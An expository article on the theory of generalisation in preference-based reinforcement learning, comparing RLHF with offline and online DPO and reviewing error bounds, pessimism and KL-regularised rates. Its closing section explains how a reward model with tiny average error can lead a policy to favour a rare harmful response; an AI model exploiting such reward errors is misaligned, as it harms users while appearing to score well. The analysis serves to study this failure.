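# Generalisation in preference-based reinforcement learning: theory, and how offline preference optimisation differs from on-policy methods

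## Two ways to learn from preferences, and what generalisation means for each

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train a decision-making system from comparisons instead of scores. An annotator, either a person or a model standing in for one, picks the better of two outputs, and a training algorithm uses many such choices to change what the system produces. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to research on "dueling bandits", where a learner searches for the best action by comparing actions in pairs. It also gives the usual reason for using comparisons, which is that people struggle to score an answer accurately and find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer.

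The best-known application is in large language models, where developers take a model that can already continue text fluently and use comparisons to make its answers more helpful or less harmful. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, drops the reward model and fits the language model directly to the comparisons. Both methods can start from the same data and the same statistical assumption, and in theory they pursue the same goal. But they train the language model on different text, so their errors on new responses and new prompts can differ.

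### The shared setting

A prompt $x$ is a piece of text such as a question, and a response $y$ is a possible answer to it. The policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. A language model writes a response token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The data consist of $n$ preference labels, each containing a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

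To get from labels to something a policy can maximise, both routes usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It posits a true reward $r^*(x,y)$ that nobody observes, and sets the chance of preferring one response to another at

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula from an older theory of choice. It assumes that the annotator perceives the reward of each response plus random noise, drawn independently from a standard Gumbel distribution, and picks the response with the larger total. Labels are therefore noisy even when the reward is exactly right, and more so when the two responses are close in quality. The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so adding any function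 $f(x)$ of the prompt to the reward leaves the probability of every label unchanged. No number of labels can therefore determine the absolute level of the reward. The model also assumes that preferences are transitive, which may not hold for a group of annotators. The paper gives an example of three annotators who each rank three answers consistently but whose pooled choices form a cycle.

The goal is a policy with high true reward that stays close to a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model from which training starts. The KL-regularised objective expresses this as

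$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r^*(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where the KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The number $\beta > 0$ sets the price of straying. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which a learned reward is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

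### RLHF, stage by stage

RLHF normally begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model on good example answers. The result serves as the reference policy. Developers then sample pairs of responses, collect labels, and fit a reward model $r_\phi$ by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is ordinary logistic classification to predict which response won. The reward model is often the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs one number.

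The last stage is reinforcement learning. At each step the algorithm takes a batch from a set of $m$ prompts, samples responses from the current policy, scores them with $r_\phi$, subtracts the KL penalty, and updates the policy to make the better-scoring responses more likely. This stage does not use the labels directly, and its prompts do not need any. The standard algorithm for the update is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the token probabilities. Some newer algorithms, such as GRPO, sample $K$ responses to each prompt and compare each response's score with the group average.

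### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reinforcement learning. Their derivation begins with the objective above, for an arbitrary reward $r$ and a single prompt. Maximising it over all distributions $\pi$ is the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right].$$

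Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy according to the reward:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. So $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy for the reward $r$.

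The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But it can be turned round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model contains only differences between rewards for the same prompt. When Rafailov and colleagues substitute this expression into the model, $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains is the probability of a label in terms of policies only. Now put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the optimal one. Its implicit reward, written $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$, is $\beta$ times the log-ratio $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Maximising the likelihood of the labels then amounts to minimising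 the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, with the implicit reward in place of $r_\phi$. This change of variables loses no generality if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability and $\pi_\theta$ can be any distribution. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, each set of rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt contains exactly one reward of the implicit form. A real network of limited size may not satisfy the second condition.

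For example, suppose two summaries A and B of the same post have true rewards 1.5 and 0.5. The Bradley-Terry model gives A a $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ chance of being preferred. Suppose the annotator picks A, and $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues. Partway through training, the log-probability of A has risen from −40 under the reference policy to −38, and that of B has fallen from −42 to −45. The implicit rewards are $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ and $0.1 \times (-3) = -0.3$. Their difference is 0.5, so the policy assigns the observed label a probability of $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.62 \approx 0.47$. At the start of training, when the policy and reference agree, the loss on any label is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the annotator had picked B, the loss would now be about 0.97.

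The policy in the example is still far from optimal. To reproduce the true reward difference of 1, the two log-ratios must differ by 10, so the odds of A over B must grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, relative to the reference policy. So far they have grown by a factor of $e^5$, about 150. With only one label for this pair, the loss also keeps falling after the policy passes the correct factor, because a single win for A is most likely if A always wins. Finding where to stop requires more labels, on this pair or on others that share its features.

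### Three choices behind "offline" and "on-policy"

The contrast between DPO and RLHF, commonly described as offline versus on-policy, combines three choices that a developer can make separately.

Methods for learning from preferences differ in three ways. The first is whether the reward is explicit, in a separate model, or implicit in the policy's probabilities. The second is whether the responses used to update the policy come from the current policy or from a stored dataset, whose responses another model may have written. The third is whether the preference labels are fresh, meaning that the annotator judges new responses during training, or were all collected beforehand.

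Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, classify methods in nearly the same way, but they count a reward model's score on a new response as online feedback, so they class the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF as online. This difference matters for generalisation because a fixed reward model adds no information about the annotator beyond the labels it was trained on. The table below therefore counts labels as fresh only when the annotator makes new judgements.

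| Method | Reward | Responses that update the policy | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | Explicit | Current policy | Fixed |
| Offline DPO | Implicit | Stored dataset | Fixed |
| Online DPO | Implicit | Current policy | Fresh |
| RLHF with repeated relabelling | Explicit | Current policy | Fresh, in rounds |

The usual vocabulary obscures the fact that standard RLHF trains the policy on its own samples but usually takes its reward from the same kind of fixed labels that offline DPO uses. Guo and colleagues note that developers often keep the reward model fixed while the policy trains, so its scores may become less reliable as the policy's output drifts away from the text that the annotators saw. RLHF with repeated relabelling addresses this by returning to the annotator for new labels. In the loop that Dong and colleagues describe, developers update the policy on all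 the data so far, draw new pairs of responses to sampled prompts, have them labelled, add them to the dataset and repeat. Dong and colleagues cite Anthropic's early work on Claude and Meta's Llama 2 as cases where this improved the model.

Online DPO applies the DPO loss to pairs of responses that the current policy has just produced and an annotator has just compared. In Guo and colleagues' version, the annotator is a larger language model. The policy's parameters affect both which responses are sampled and the loss on those responses, whereas in standard RLHF they affect the sampling and in offline DPO they affect only the loss. Guo and colleagues treat the sampled pair as fixed when they differentiate the loss, so each update has the same form as an offline DPO update on newer data.

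A method's name can suggest that its labels are newer than they are. Dong and colleagues could not afford human annotators, so they first trained a preference model on public datasets and then used it to label the new responses in each round. If the preferences that matter are a person's, this procedure belongs with the methods that use fixed labels, even though it generates new responses.

Comparisons between whole methods are hard to interpret for the same reason. In Guo and colleagues' study, human raters comparing summaries of Reddit posts preferred online DPO to offline DPO in about 64% of cases and offline DPO in about 8%, and the rest were ties. But the two methods differed in where their responses came from and when those responses were labelled, and online DPO used labels from a language model while offline DPO used human labels. The result supports the online method as a whole but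 doesn't show which of these differences was responsible.

### What the theory measures

"Generalisation" refers to several quantities in this literature, and a method can do well on one and badly on another. Each also depends on whether the trained policy faces new responses to familiar prompts, new prompts from the training distribution, or new prompts from a different distribution. Most bounds cover new prompts only when they come from the training distribution.

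**Held-out preference accuracy** is the share of unseen labelled pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher reward. It can be measured for a reward model or for DPO's implicit reward. Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of test pairs. Dong and colleagues report that a reward model with eight billion parameters scored 99.4% on ordinary chat pairs from RewardBench, a public test set, but 65.1% on a harder chat subset. Label noise also limits accuracy. On pairs like the one in the example above, even the true reward agrees with the annotator only 73% of the time. Accuracy also ignores how much higher the preferred response's reward is. The half-trained policy in the example counts as correct because it ranks A over B, although its odds are still below the optimum by a factor of about 150.

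**Reward estimation error** is the distance between the learned reward and the true one. Theorists often take the reward to be linear, $r(x,y) = \langle \theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle$, with $\phi$ a fixed list of $d_R$ numerical features of the prompt and response, and measure how far the estimate $\hat\theta$ lies from the true $\theta^*$. The mistake on a particular comparison is then

$$\big\langle \hat\theta - \theta^*,\; \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)\big\rangle.$$

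A new response and a new prompt both enter this formula as a new difference of features. The error is small if the labelled pairs varied in the direction of that difference, and may be large if they did not. For nonlinear rewards, we have to specify which pairs the error is averaged over, because the average over the labelled pairs may differ greatly from the average over what the trained policy generates.

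A policy's **generalisation gap** is the difference between its estimated value on the training sample and its true value. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, define it as $|J(\pi) - J_S(\pi)|$, where $J_S$ replaces the average over all prompts with an average over the $m$ training prompts. They contrast this with earlier work that bounds the reward parameters and then treats policy optimisation as exact. Their analysis makes the strong simplifying assumption that the true reward is available for every response, so it uses no preference labels, and the sample size in its bounds is the number of prompts.

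In practice the training algorithm also sees only finitely many responses to each prompt. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which concerns rewards that a program can check, separates the two sources of error. Write $\bar r(x)$ for the policy's expected reward on prompt $x$, and let $y_{ij}$ be the $j$-th of $K$ sampled responses to prompt $x_i$. Then

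$$\mathbb{E}_x[\bar r(x)] - \frac{1}{mK}\sum_{i,j} r(x_i,y_{ij}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x[\bar r(x)] - \frac1m \sum_i \bar r(x_i)}_{\text{error from new prompts}} + \underbrace{\frac1m \sum_i \Big(\bar r(x_i) - \frac1K\sum_j r(x_i,y_{ij})\Big)}_{\text{error from sampled responses}}.$$

For a given policy, the prompt term does not contain $K$. Sampling a thousand responses to each of ten questions estimates the policy's performance on those questions precisely, but does not reduce the uncertainty about its performance on an eleventh.

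When the reward is an estimate $\hat r$, the gap also includes the average of $r^*(x,y) - \hat r(x,y)$ over the policy's responses. Since labels do not determine the level of the reward, this average is meaningful only under a convention, such as rewards averaging zero for each prompt, or when comparing two policies. Because the average depends on which responses the policy produces, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats the reward model and the policy as coupled. As the policy changes, it can move to responses on which the reward model is less reliable, and further optimisation amplifies the error. The analysis also includes the error that arises because practical systems estimate the KL penalty from sampled text and clip it.

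**Suboptimality**, which is what a developer ultimately cares about, is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the learned one, $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$. Li and colleagues bound it by the sum of the generalisation gap, an optimisation error for training that stops short of the best fit to the sample, and a concentration error for the difference between the best value on the sample and the best true value. A small generalisation gap does not by itself guarantee low suboptimality. A developer who deploys the reference policy without any training has almost no generalisation gap, because the training prompts never influenced the policy, but gets none of the improvement that training could have brought.

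These definitions apply differently to the two routes. In RLHF, the reward model has to generalise from $n$ labelled pairs to the responses the policy generates during training, and the policy has to generalise from $m$ training prompts, with $K$ responses each, to new prompts. Extra unlabelled prompts help only with the second step. Offline DPO has a single step. Its policy generates no responses during training, so there is no measured value on the training sample from which to calculate a generalisation gap. Training measures only how well the policy's probabilities order the responses in $n$ stored pairs. Any guarantee about the quality of the policy's answers must relate that ordering to the true value of responses that may resemble none of the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO policies generalise outside the training distribution, compared with policies trained on an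 explicit reward.

Nearly all the guarantees involve two conditions, coverage and realisability. Coverage is how well the data include the responses that a given policy would produce. Theorists usually measure it by a ratio of probabilities or by how fully the features in the data span the relevant directions. Realisability assumes that the model class being fitted contains the target. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes whether a reward model with $d_R$ parameters can represent the reward from whether a policy with $d_P$ parameters can represent the optimal policy, since either can hold while the other fails.

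## Error bounds that start from the estimated reward

The oldest and largest family of guarantees comes from treating preference learning as reward estimation. Theorists assume that the true reward lies in the class they fit, bound the distance between the estimate and the true reward, and work out how much reward a policy built on the estimate can lose. Most of the difficulty is in the last step, because the policy may produce responses unlike the ones that annotators compared.

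### Duelling bandits and trajectory preferences

In a duelling bandit, a learner compares two actions in each round and tries to keep its regret small, where regret is the total reward lost by not playing the best action. The learner receives a new preference label each round, so it can choose comparisons where its estimates are most uncertain.

Later work extended this from single actions to trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. A response is a trajectory if we count each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Xu and colleagues (2020) studied problems with finitely many states and actions. According to *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023), Xu and colleagues used no explicit formula linking rewards to choices and relied on structural assumptions that guarantee a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more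 often than not.

*Dueling RL* (2021) covers preferences that depend on $d_R$ features of the trajectory. The leading term of its regret bound over $T$ rounds is of order $w_T\sqrt{T d_R \log T}$, where $w_T$ is the width of the confidence set around the estimated weights. The proof bounds each round's regret by $w_T$ times the remaining uncertainty about the difference between the two chosen trajectories. Comparing two trajectories that differ in an uncertain direction reduces the uncertainty in that direction, so large regret cannot keep recurring. The bound has further terms for the regret from learning how the environment responds to actions. These terms don't arise for a language model, because its next state is the existing text plus the chosen token.

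*Human-in-the-loop* (2022) goes beyond linear preferences to general function classes, using an algorithm that plans optimistically among the hypotheses consistent with the data. The algorithm is sample-efficient, but Wang and colleagues note that it is computationally inefficient in general, even with finitely many states.

Wang and colleagues also show that many of these specialised techniques are unnecessary. They place an interface between the annotator and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that takes numerical rewards. The interface runs a random policy once to get a fixed trajectory $\tau_0$, and keeps a set of reward functions that fit the annotator's answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory $\tau$, the interface checks whether all the functions in the set roughly agree on $r(\tau) - r(\tau_0)$. If they do, it returns that difference without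 asking the annotator. Otherwise, it has the annotator compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ many times, converts the win rate into a reward difference, and discards the functions that no longer fit.

If the algorithm can tolerate reward errors of size $g$, it finds a near-optimal policy from as many trajectories as it would need with the true rewards, and the number of comparisons is of order $d^2/(\alpha^2 g^2)$, up to logarithmic factors. Here $d$ measures the complexity of the reward class and is about $d_R$ for linear rewards, while $\alpha$ is the smallest slope, over the possible reward differences, of the curve that turns a reward difference into a win probability. The number of comparisons therefore depends on how hard the reward is to learn and doesn't grow with the amount of reinforcement learning. But $\alpha$ can be tiny when large reward differences are possible. The logistic curve has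 slope 0.197 at a reward difference of 1 and 0.0066 at a difference of 5, so $1/\alpha^2$ rises from about 26 to about 23,000.

The dependence on the slope reflects a real limit, since Wang and colleagues prove that if the curve is flat, as it is for an annotator who always picks the better trajectory, no amount of data may be enough to identify the best policy. Suppose one action always leads to a middling outcome, and another leads to the best or the worst outcome with equal chance. Perfectly consistent labels reveal only the order of the three outcomes, but the better action depends on whether the middling reward exceeds the average of the other two. Noisy choices carry more information, because the win rate shows how large the difference in reward is. The KL-regularised objective depends on the size of these differences even for single responses, since its optimal policy weights each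 response by its exponentiated reward.

These methods choose what to compare as they go. Standard RLHF instead fits the whole reward model first. Wang and colleagues point out that, without good existing data, this requires exploration at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself, so a developer with a fixed dataset has to assess how good the data are.

### Maximum likelihood on a fixed dataset

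Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, answer this for linear rewards, $\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle$. For a language model, the fixed features $\phi(x,y)$ can be thought of as the output of the network without its last layer, and the reward model trains only a new last layer. They assume that every feature vector has length at most $L$ and that the true weights $\theta^*$ have length at most $B$. The weights must also satisfy a normalisation, because labels cannot determine the level of the reward.

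Write $z_i$ for the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in the $i$-th labelled pair. The data covariance is

$$\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top, \qquad \|v\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}.$$

The estimate $\hat\theta$ maximises the Bradley-Terry likelihood, as an ordinary reward model does. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma \le \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d_R+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB}},$$

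where $C$ is a constant. If some direction has no data at all, $\Sigma$ is not invertible, and Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it at the price of an extra term.

The square of the norm on the left is the average of $\langle\hat\theta-\theta^*, z_i\rangle^2$ over the labelled pairs, so $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma$ is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward differences on those pairs. The bound therefore controls the reward model's error on comparisons like those in the data, weighted by how often they occur there.

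The proof compares the curvature of the loss with its slope at the true weights $\theta^*$. Each pair contributes curvature equal to the slope of the logistic curve at that pair's reward difference. No difference can exceed $2LB$, so the curvature is at least $\gamma$ when measured in the $\Sigma$-norm. The slope of the loss at $\theta^*$ averages zero over the label noise, and in a particular sample its size is about $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ in the corresponding dual norm. Because $\hat\theta$ fits the sample at least as well as $\theta^*$ does, the rise in loss due to curvature, $\gamma\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2$ with $\Delta = \hat\theta-\theta^*$, cannot exceed the fall due to slope, which is at most about $\sqrt{d_R/n}\,\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$. Dividing by $\gamma\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$ gives the result.

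The constant $\gamma$ makes the bound grow exponentially with the range of the reward. (The theorem in the paper has $LB$ in the exponent, but the proof has $2LB$, which is the largest possible reward difference.) The required number of labels grows by a factor of $1/\gamma^2$, which is about 91 if reward differences can reach 2 and about 8.9 million if they can reach 8. An annotator prefers the better response 99.97% of the time at a difference of 8 and 99.99% of the time at a difference of 9, so telling these cases apart takes an enormous number of labels. This factor is a worst case, though, because the proof treats every pair as the least informative possible. When annotators mostly compare responses of similar quality, the actual curvature is much greater.

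### One thinly sampled direction

A small error on the labelled pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues prove this with a four-action example, which we can adapt to four responses to one prompt. The first feature is whether a response contains an invented citation, and the second is whether it includes a worked example. The true reward weights are $-1$ and $0.1$. Response A has both features, B has only the citation, C has neither, and D has only the worked example. D is best, with a reward of 0.1.

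Of 1,000 labels, 999 compare A with B and one compares B with C. The 999 labels give an estimate of the value of a worked example with a standard error of about 0.06. Only the remaining label gives information about the value of an invented citation, and B wins that comparison with probability $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$. If B wins, maximum likelihood sets the first weight to its upper limit. Suppose that limit is 2 and the estimate of the second weight is 0.16.

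The first weight is wrong by 3 and the second by 0.06. The covariance is nearly diagonal, with entries 0.001 and 0.999, so the error on the labelled pairs is

$$\sqrt{0.001\times 3^2 + 0.999\times 0.06^2} \approx \sqrt{0.0090+0.0036} \approx 0.11.$$

Despite that seemingly good result, a greedy policy, which always picks the response with the highest estimated reward, picks A, whose true reward is $-0.9$, and loses a full point. If the developer collects 100,000 labels in the same way, with still only one label on citations, the error on the labelled pairs falls to about 0.01 and the policy still picks A. The expected loss stays near 0.27 no matter how many labels compare A with B. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound of 0.1 for their construction. In their simulations, with 10 to 500 labels and 100 repetitions at each size, the reward error shrinks while the greedy policy remains poor.

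A KL penalty alone doesn't solve the problem here. Suppose the reference policy gives each response a probability of one quarter. Moving all the probability to A incurs a penalty of $\beta\log 4$, the same as moving it all to D. The penalty depends on how likely a response is under the reference policy, but the error in the reward depends on which pairs annotators have compared. The two correspond when the labelled pairs are a fair sample of the reference policy's responses, which they aren't in this dataset.

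### Pessimism

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism, which means choosing the policy with the best guaranteed value instead of the best estimated value. Let $f$ be the right-hand side of the error bound above. With high probability the true weights lie within distance $f$ of $\hat\theta$ in the norm $\|\cdot\|_\Sigma$. For each policy, the pessimistic algorithm finds the lowest value that any weights in this set would give it. With $\bar\phi_\pi$ for the policy's average feature vector, that value is

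$$\hat J(\pi) = \langle\hat\theta,\bar\phi_\pi - v\rangle - f\,\|\bar\phi_\pi - v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

The first term is the estimated reward, and the second is a penalty that is large when the policy depends on directions with little data. Subtracting the reference vector $v$ prevents a policy from looking uncertain merely because the overall level of the reward is unknown. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting $v$ to the feature vector that appears most often in the data.

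In the example, suppose C is the reference point and the radius $f$ is 0.2, which is large enough to include the true weights.

| Response | True reward | Estimated reward | Penalty | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: citation and worked example | −0.9 | 2.16 | 6.33 | −4.17 |
| B: citation only | −1.0 | 2.00 | 6.32 | −4.32 |
| C: neither | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D: worked example only | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | −0.04 |

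The pessimistic rule picks C and loses 0.1 instead of 1. With 10,000 labels collected in the same way, $f$ falls to about 0.063, and the penalty on D falls with it. If the estimate for D is now 0.12, its pessimistic value is about 0.06 and the rule picks D. The penalty on A is still about 6.3, because the data still contain only one label on citations. But when C wins the single comparison, which happens 73% of the time, the greedy rule usually picks D, and with 1,000 labels it does better than the pessimistic rule by 0.1.

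The general guarantee follows from splitting the loss into three parts. Here $J$ is the expected true reward, without a KL penalty, measured from the same reference point as $\hat J$:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat J$. The last is at most zero, with high probability, because $\hat J$ is a lower bound on the true value. Only the error at the best policy remains:

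$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) \le 2f\,\|\bar\phi_{\pi^*}-v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

So the data need to cover the best policy but need not cover the bad ones. Without pessimism, $\hat J$ would be the plain estimate, and the last bracket would be the amount by which that estimate is too high for the learned policy. Since the optimiser selects policies with high estimates, it tends to pick ones where this error is large.

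Zhu and colleagues also show that every algorithm has a suboptimality of at least order $\Lambda\sqrt{d_R/n}$ on some problem, where $\Lambda$ is the largest allowed value of the coverage term. This lower bound matches the upper bound in its dependence on the number of labels, the dimension and the coverage. It lacks the exponential factor, so it leaves open whether that factor is necessary.

### Beyond linear rewards

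The linear analysis extends poorly to the reward models that matter most in practice, such as neural networks with trainable features. When Zhu and colleagues allow the reward to be nonlinear in its parameters, their bound gains a term that stays positive no matter how many labels there are.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by defining the confidence set through the likelihood. Their algorithm keeps every reward function in the class whose log-likelihood on the labels is within a fixed margin of the best, and returns the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. As with Zhu and colleagues' vector $v$, it subtracts the average reward of a reference distribution before comparing policies. The error bound depends on the size of the reward class through its bracketing number, which is the number of pairs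 of upper and lower functions needed to enclose every member of the class to a given precision. For linear rewards, the logarithm of this number grows in proportion to $d_R$, and the results recover those of Zhu and colleagues.

Zhan and colleagues also measure coverage using the reward class. Their coefficient is the largest ratio of a candidate reward's error on the target policy to its error on the labelled pairs. It is never larger than the usual ratio of trajectory probabilities and can be much smaller, because two responses with no wording in common may share the qualities on which the reward depends. If the coefficient is finite, the number of labels needed to compete with the target policy grows only polynomially.

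They also prove lower bounds that separate this problem from ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the data include a reward for every step. With those rewards, it can be enough for the data to cover the individual steps of a good trajectory, but when annotators judge only whole trajectories, the data need to provide information about the trajectory as a whole.

This method is difficult to use directly because searching for the best policy under the worst reward in a general class is computationally hard. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty term in the training objective. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists achieving sufficient conservatism among the main challenges for offline methods.

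### A faster rate with KL regularisation

In all these offline results the error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so reaching a suboptimality of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ labels. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024; NeurIPS 2025) shows that, for the KL-regularised objective, on the order of $1/\epsilon$ labels is enough when $\epsilon$ is small.

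Earlier analyses bounded the loss by the average size of the reward error, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, and so gained nothing from the KL term. Zhao and colleagues keep it. For any policy, the regularised loss equals $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. If $\hat\pi$ is the exact optimum for the estimated reward $\hat r$, their argument gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) \le \frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\tilde\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)\big],$$

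where $\tilde\pi$ is the optimal policy for some reward between $\hat r$ and $r^*$. The loss now depends on the square of the reward error, which shrinks as $1/n$.

Suppose two responses have equal true rewards and equal reference probabilities, and $\beta = 1$. If the reward model's estimate for one of them is 0.1 too high, the policy gives that response a probability of 52.5%, and the objective falls by 0.00125. With an error of 0.01, the loss is a hundred times smaller. For a greedy policy, an arbitrarily small error can change which response it chooses, and its worst-case loss falls only in proportion to the error.

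The faster rate applies roughly when $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\beta$. Ignoring constants and the size of the reward class, the required number of labels is the smaller of $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ and $1/\epsilon^2$. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the two expressions equal 10,000 and 1,000,000. If $\beta$ falls to 0.001, both equal 1,000,000 and the faster rate no longer reduces the number of labels. A larger $\beta$ penalises deviation from the reference more strongly, which makes the optimal policy easier to find, but that policy stays closer to the reference and may have a lower true reward.

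These bounds still depend on coverage. Zhao and colleagues' main condition divides the squared error of a candidate reward at any single response by the variance of that error over the reference policy's responses. The coefficient $D^2$ is the largest possible value of this ratio, after allowing for a shift that depends only on the prompt. For a linear reward and a well-chosen reference policy, $D^2$ can be as low as order $d_R$.

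Their algorithm collects labels in two rounds. It first samples pairs from the reference policy, has them labelled, fits a reward, and computes the corresponding regularised policy. It then samples new pairs from this intermediate policy, has them labelled too, and fits the final reward to all the data. If $N$ is the size of the reward class at the relevant precision and $r_{\max}$ bounds the reward, the two rounds need on the order of

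$$\frac{D^2}{\beta^2}\,e^{r_{\max}}\log N \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\,e^{r_{\max}}\log N$$

labels. The first round makes the reward accurate to within about $\beta$ everywhere. The intermediate policy's probabilities are then within a constant factor of those that matter for the final policy, so the second round collects labels where they are needed. $D^2$ appears only in the first round, whose size barely depends on $\epsilon$.

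Labels on the reference policy's responses alone are enough for the faster $1/\epsilon$ rate. By the definition of $D^2$, the variance in the inequality above is at most $D^2$ times the variance under the reference policy, so these labels give a requirement of order $D^2/(\beta\epsilon)$, again leaving out $e^{r_{\max}}$ and $\log N$. With a second round of fresh labels, poor coverage adds a number of labels that doesn't depend on $\epsilon$, instead of multiplying the whole requirement. In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, with five actions and ten-dimensional features, two rounds gave a much smaller loss than the same number of labels from the reference policy. How learners can explore with fresh labels when the reference policy covers too little is a separate problem.

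Zhao and colleagues also consider the condition that no policy within a certain KL distance of the reference makes any response more than $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ times as likely as the reference does. The number of samples needed is then of order $C_{\mathrm{loc}}/(\beta\epsilon)$. They leave open whether $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ could instead appear only in an added term that does not depend on $\epsilon$. Under both conditions, the number of samples still depends exponentially on the reward range.

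### Low reward error and high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a result that seems to contradict these guarantees. For any fixed average error, however small, there are training distributions on which a reward model can achieve that error and still lead to a policy with high regret. This can happen when the data give very little probability to some bad behaviour. A reward model can then greatly overestimate the reward for that behaviour while barely increasing its average error, and a policy optimised for that reward will favour the behaviour.

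For instance, suppose one harmful response makes up one in a thousand of the training responses and has a true reward of 0, while every other response has a true reward of 1. A reward model that assigns 1.1 to the harmful response and is correct everywhere else has an average error of only 0.0011, but its greedy policy always produces the harmful response.

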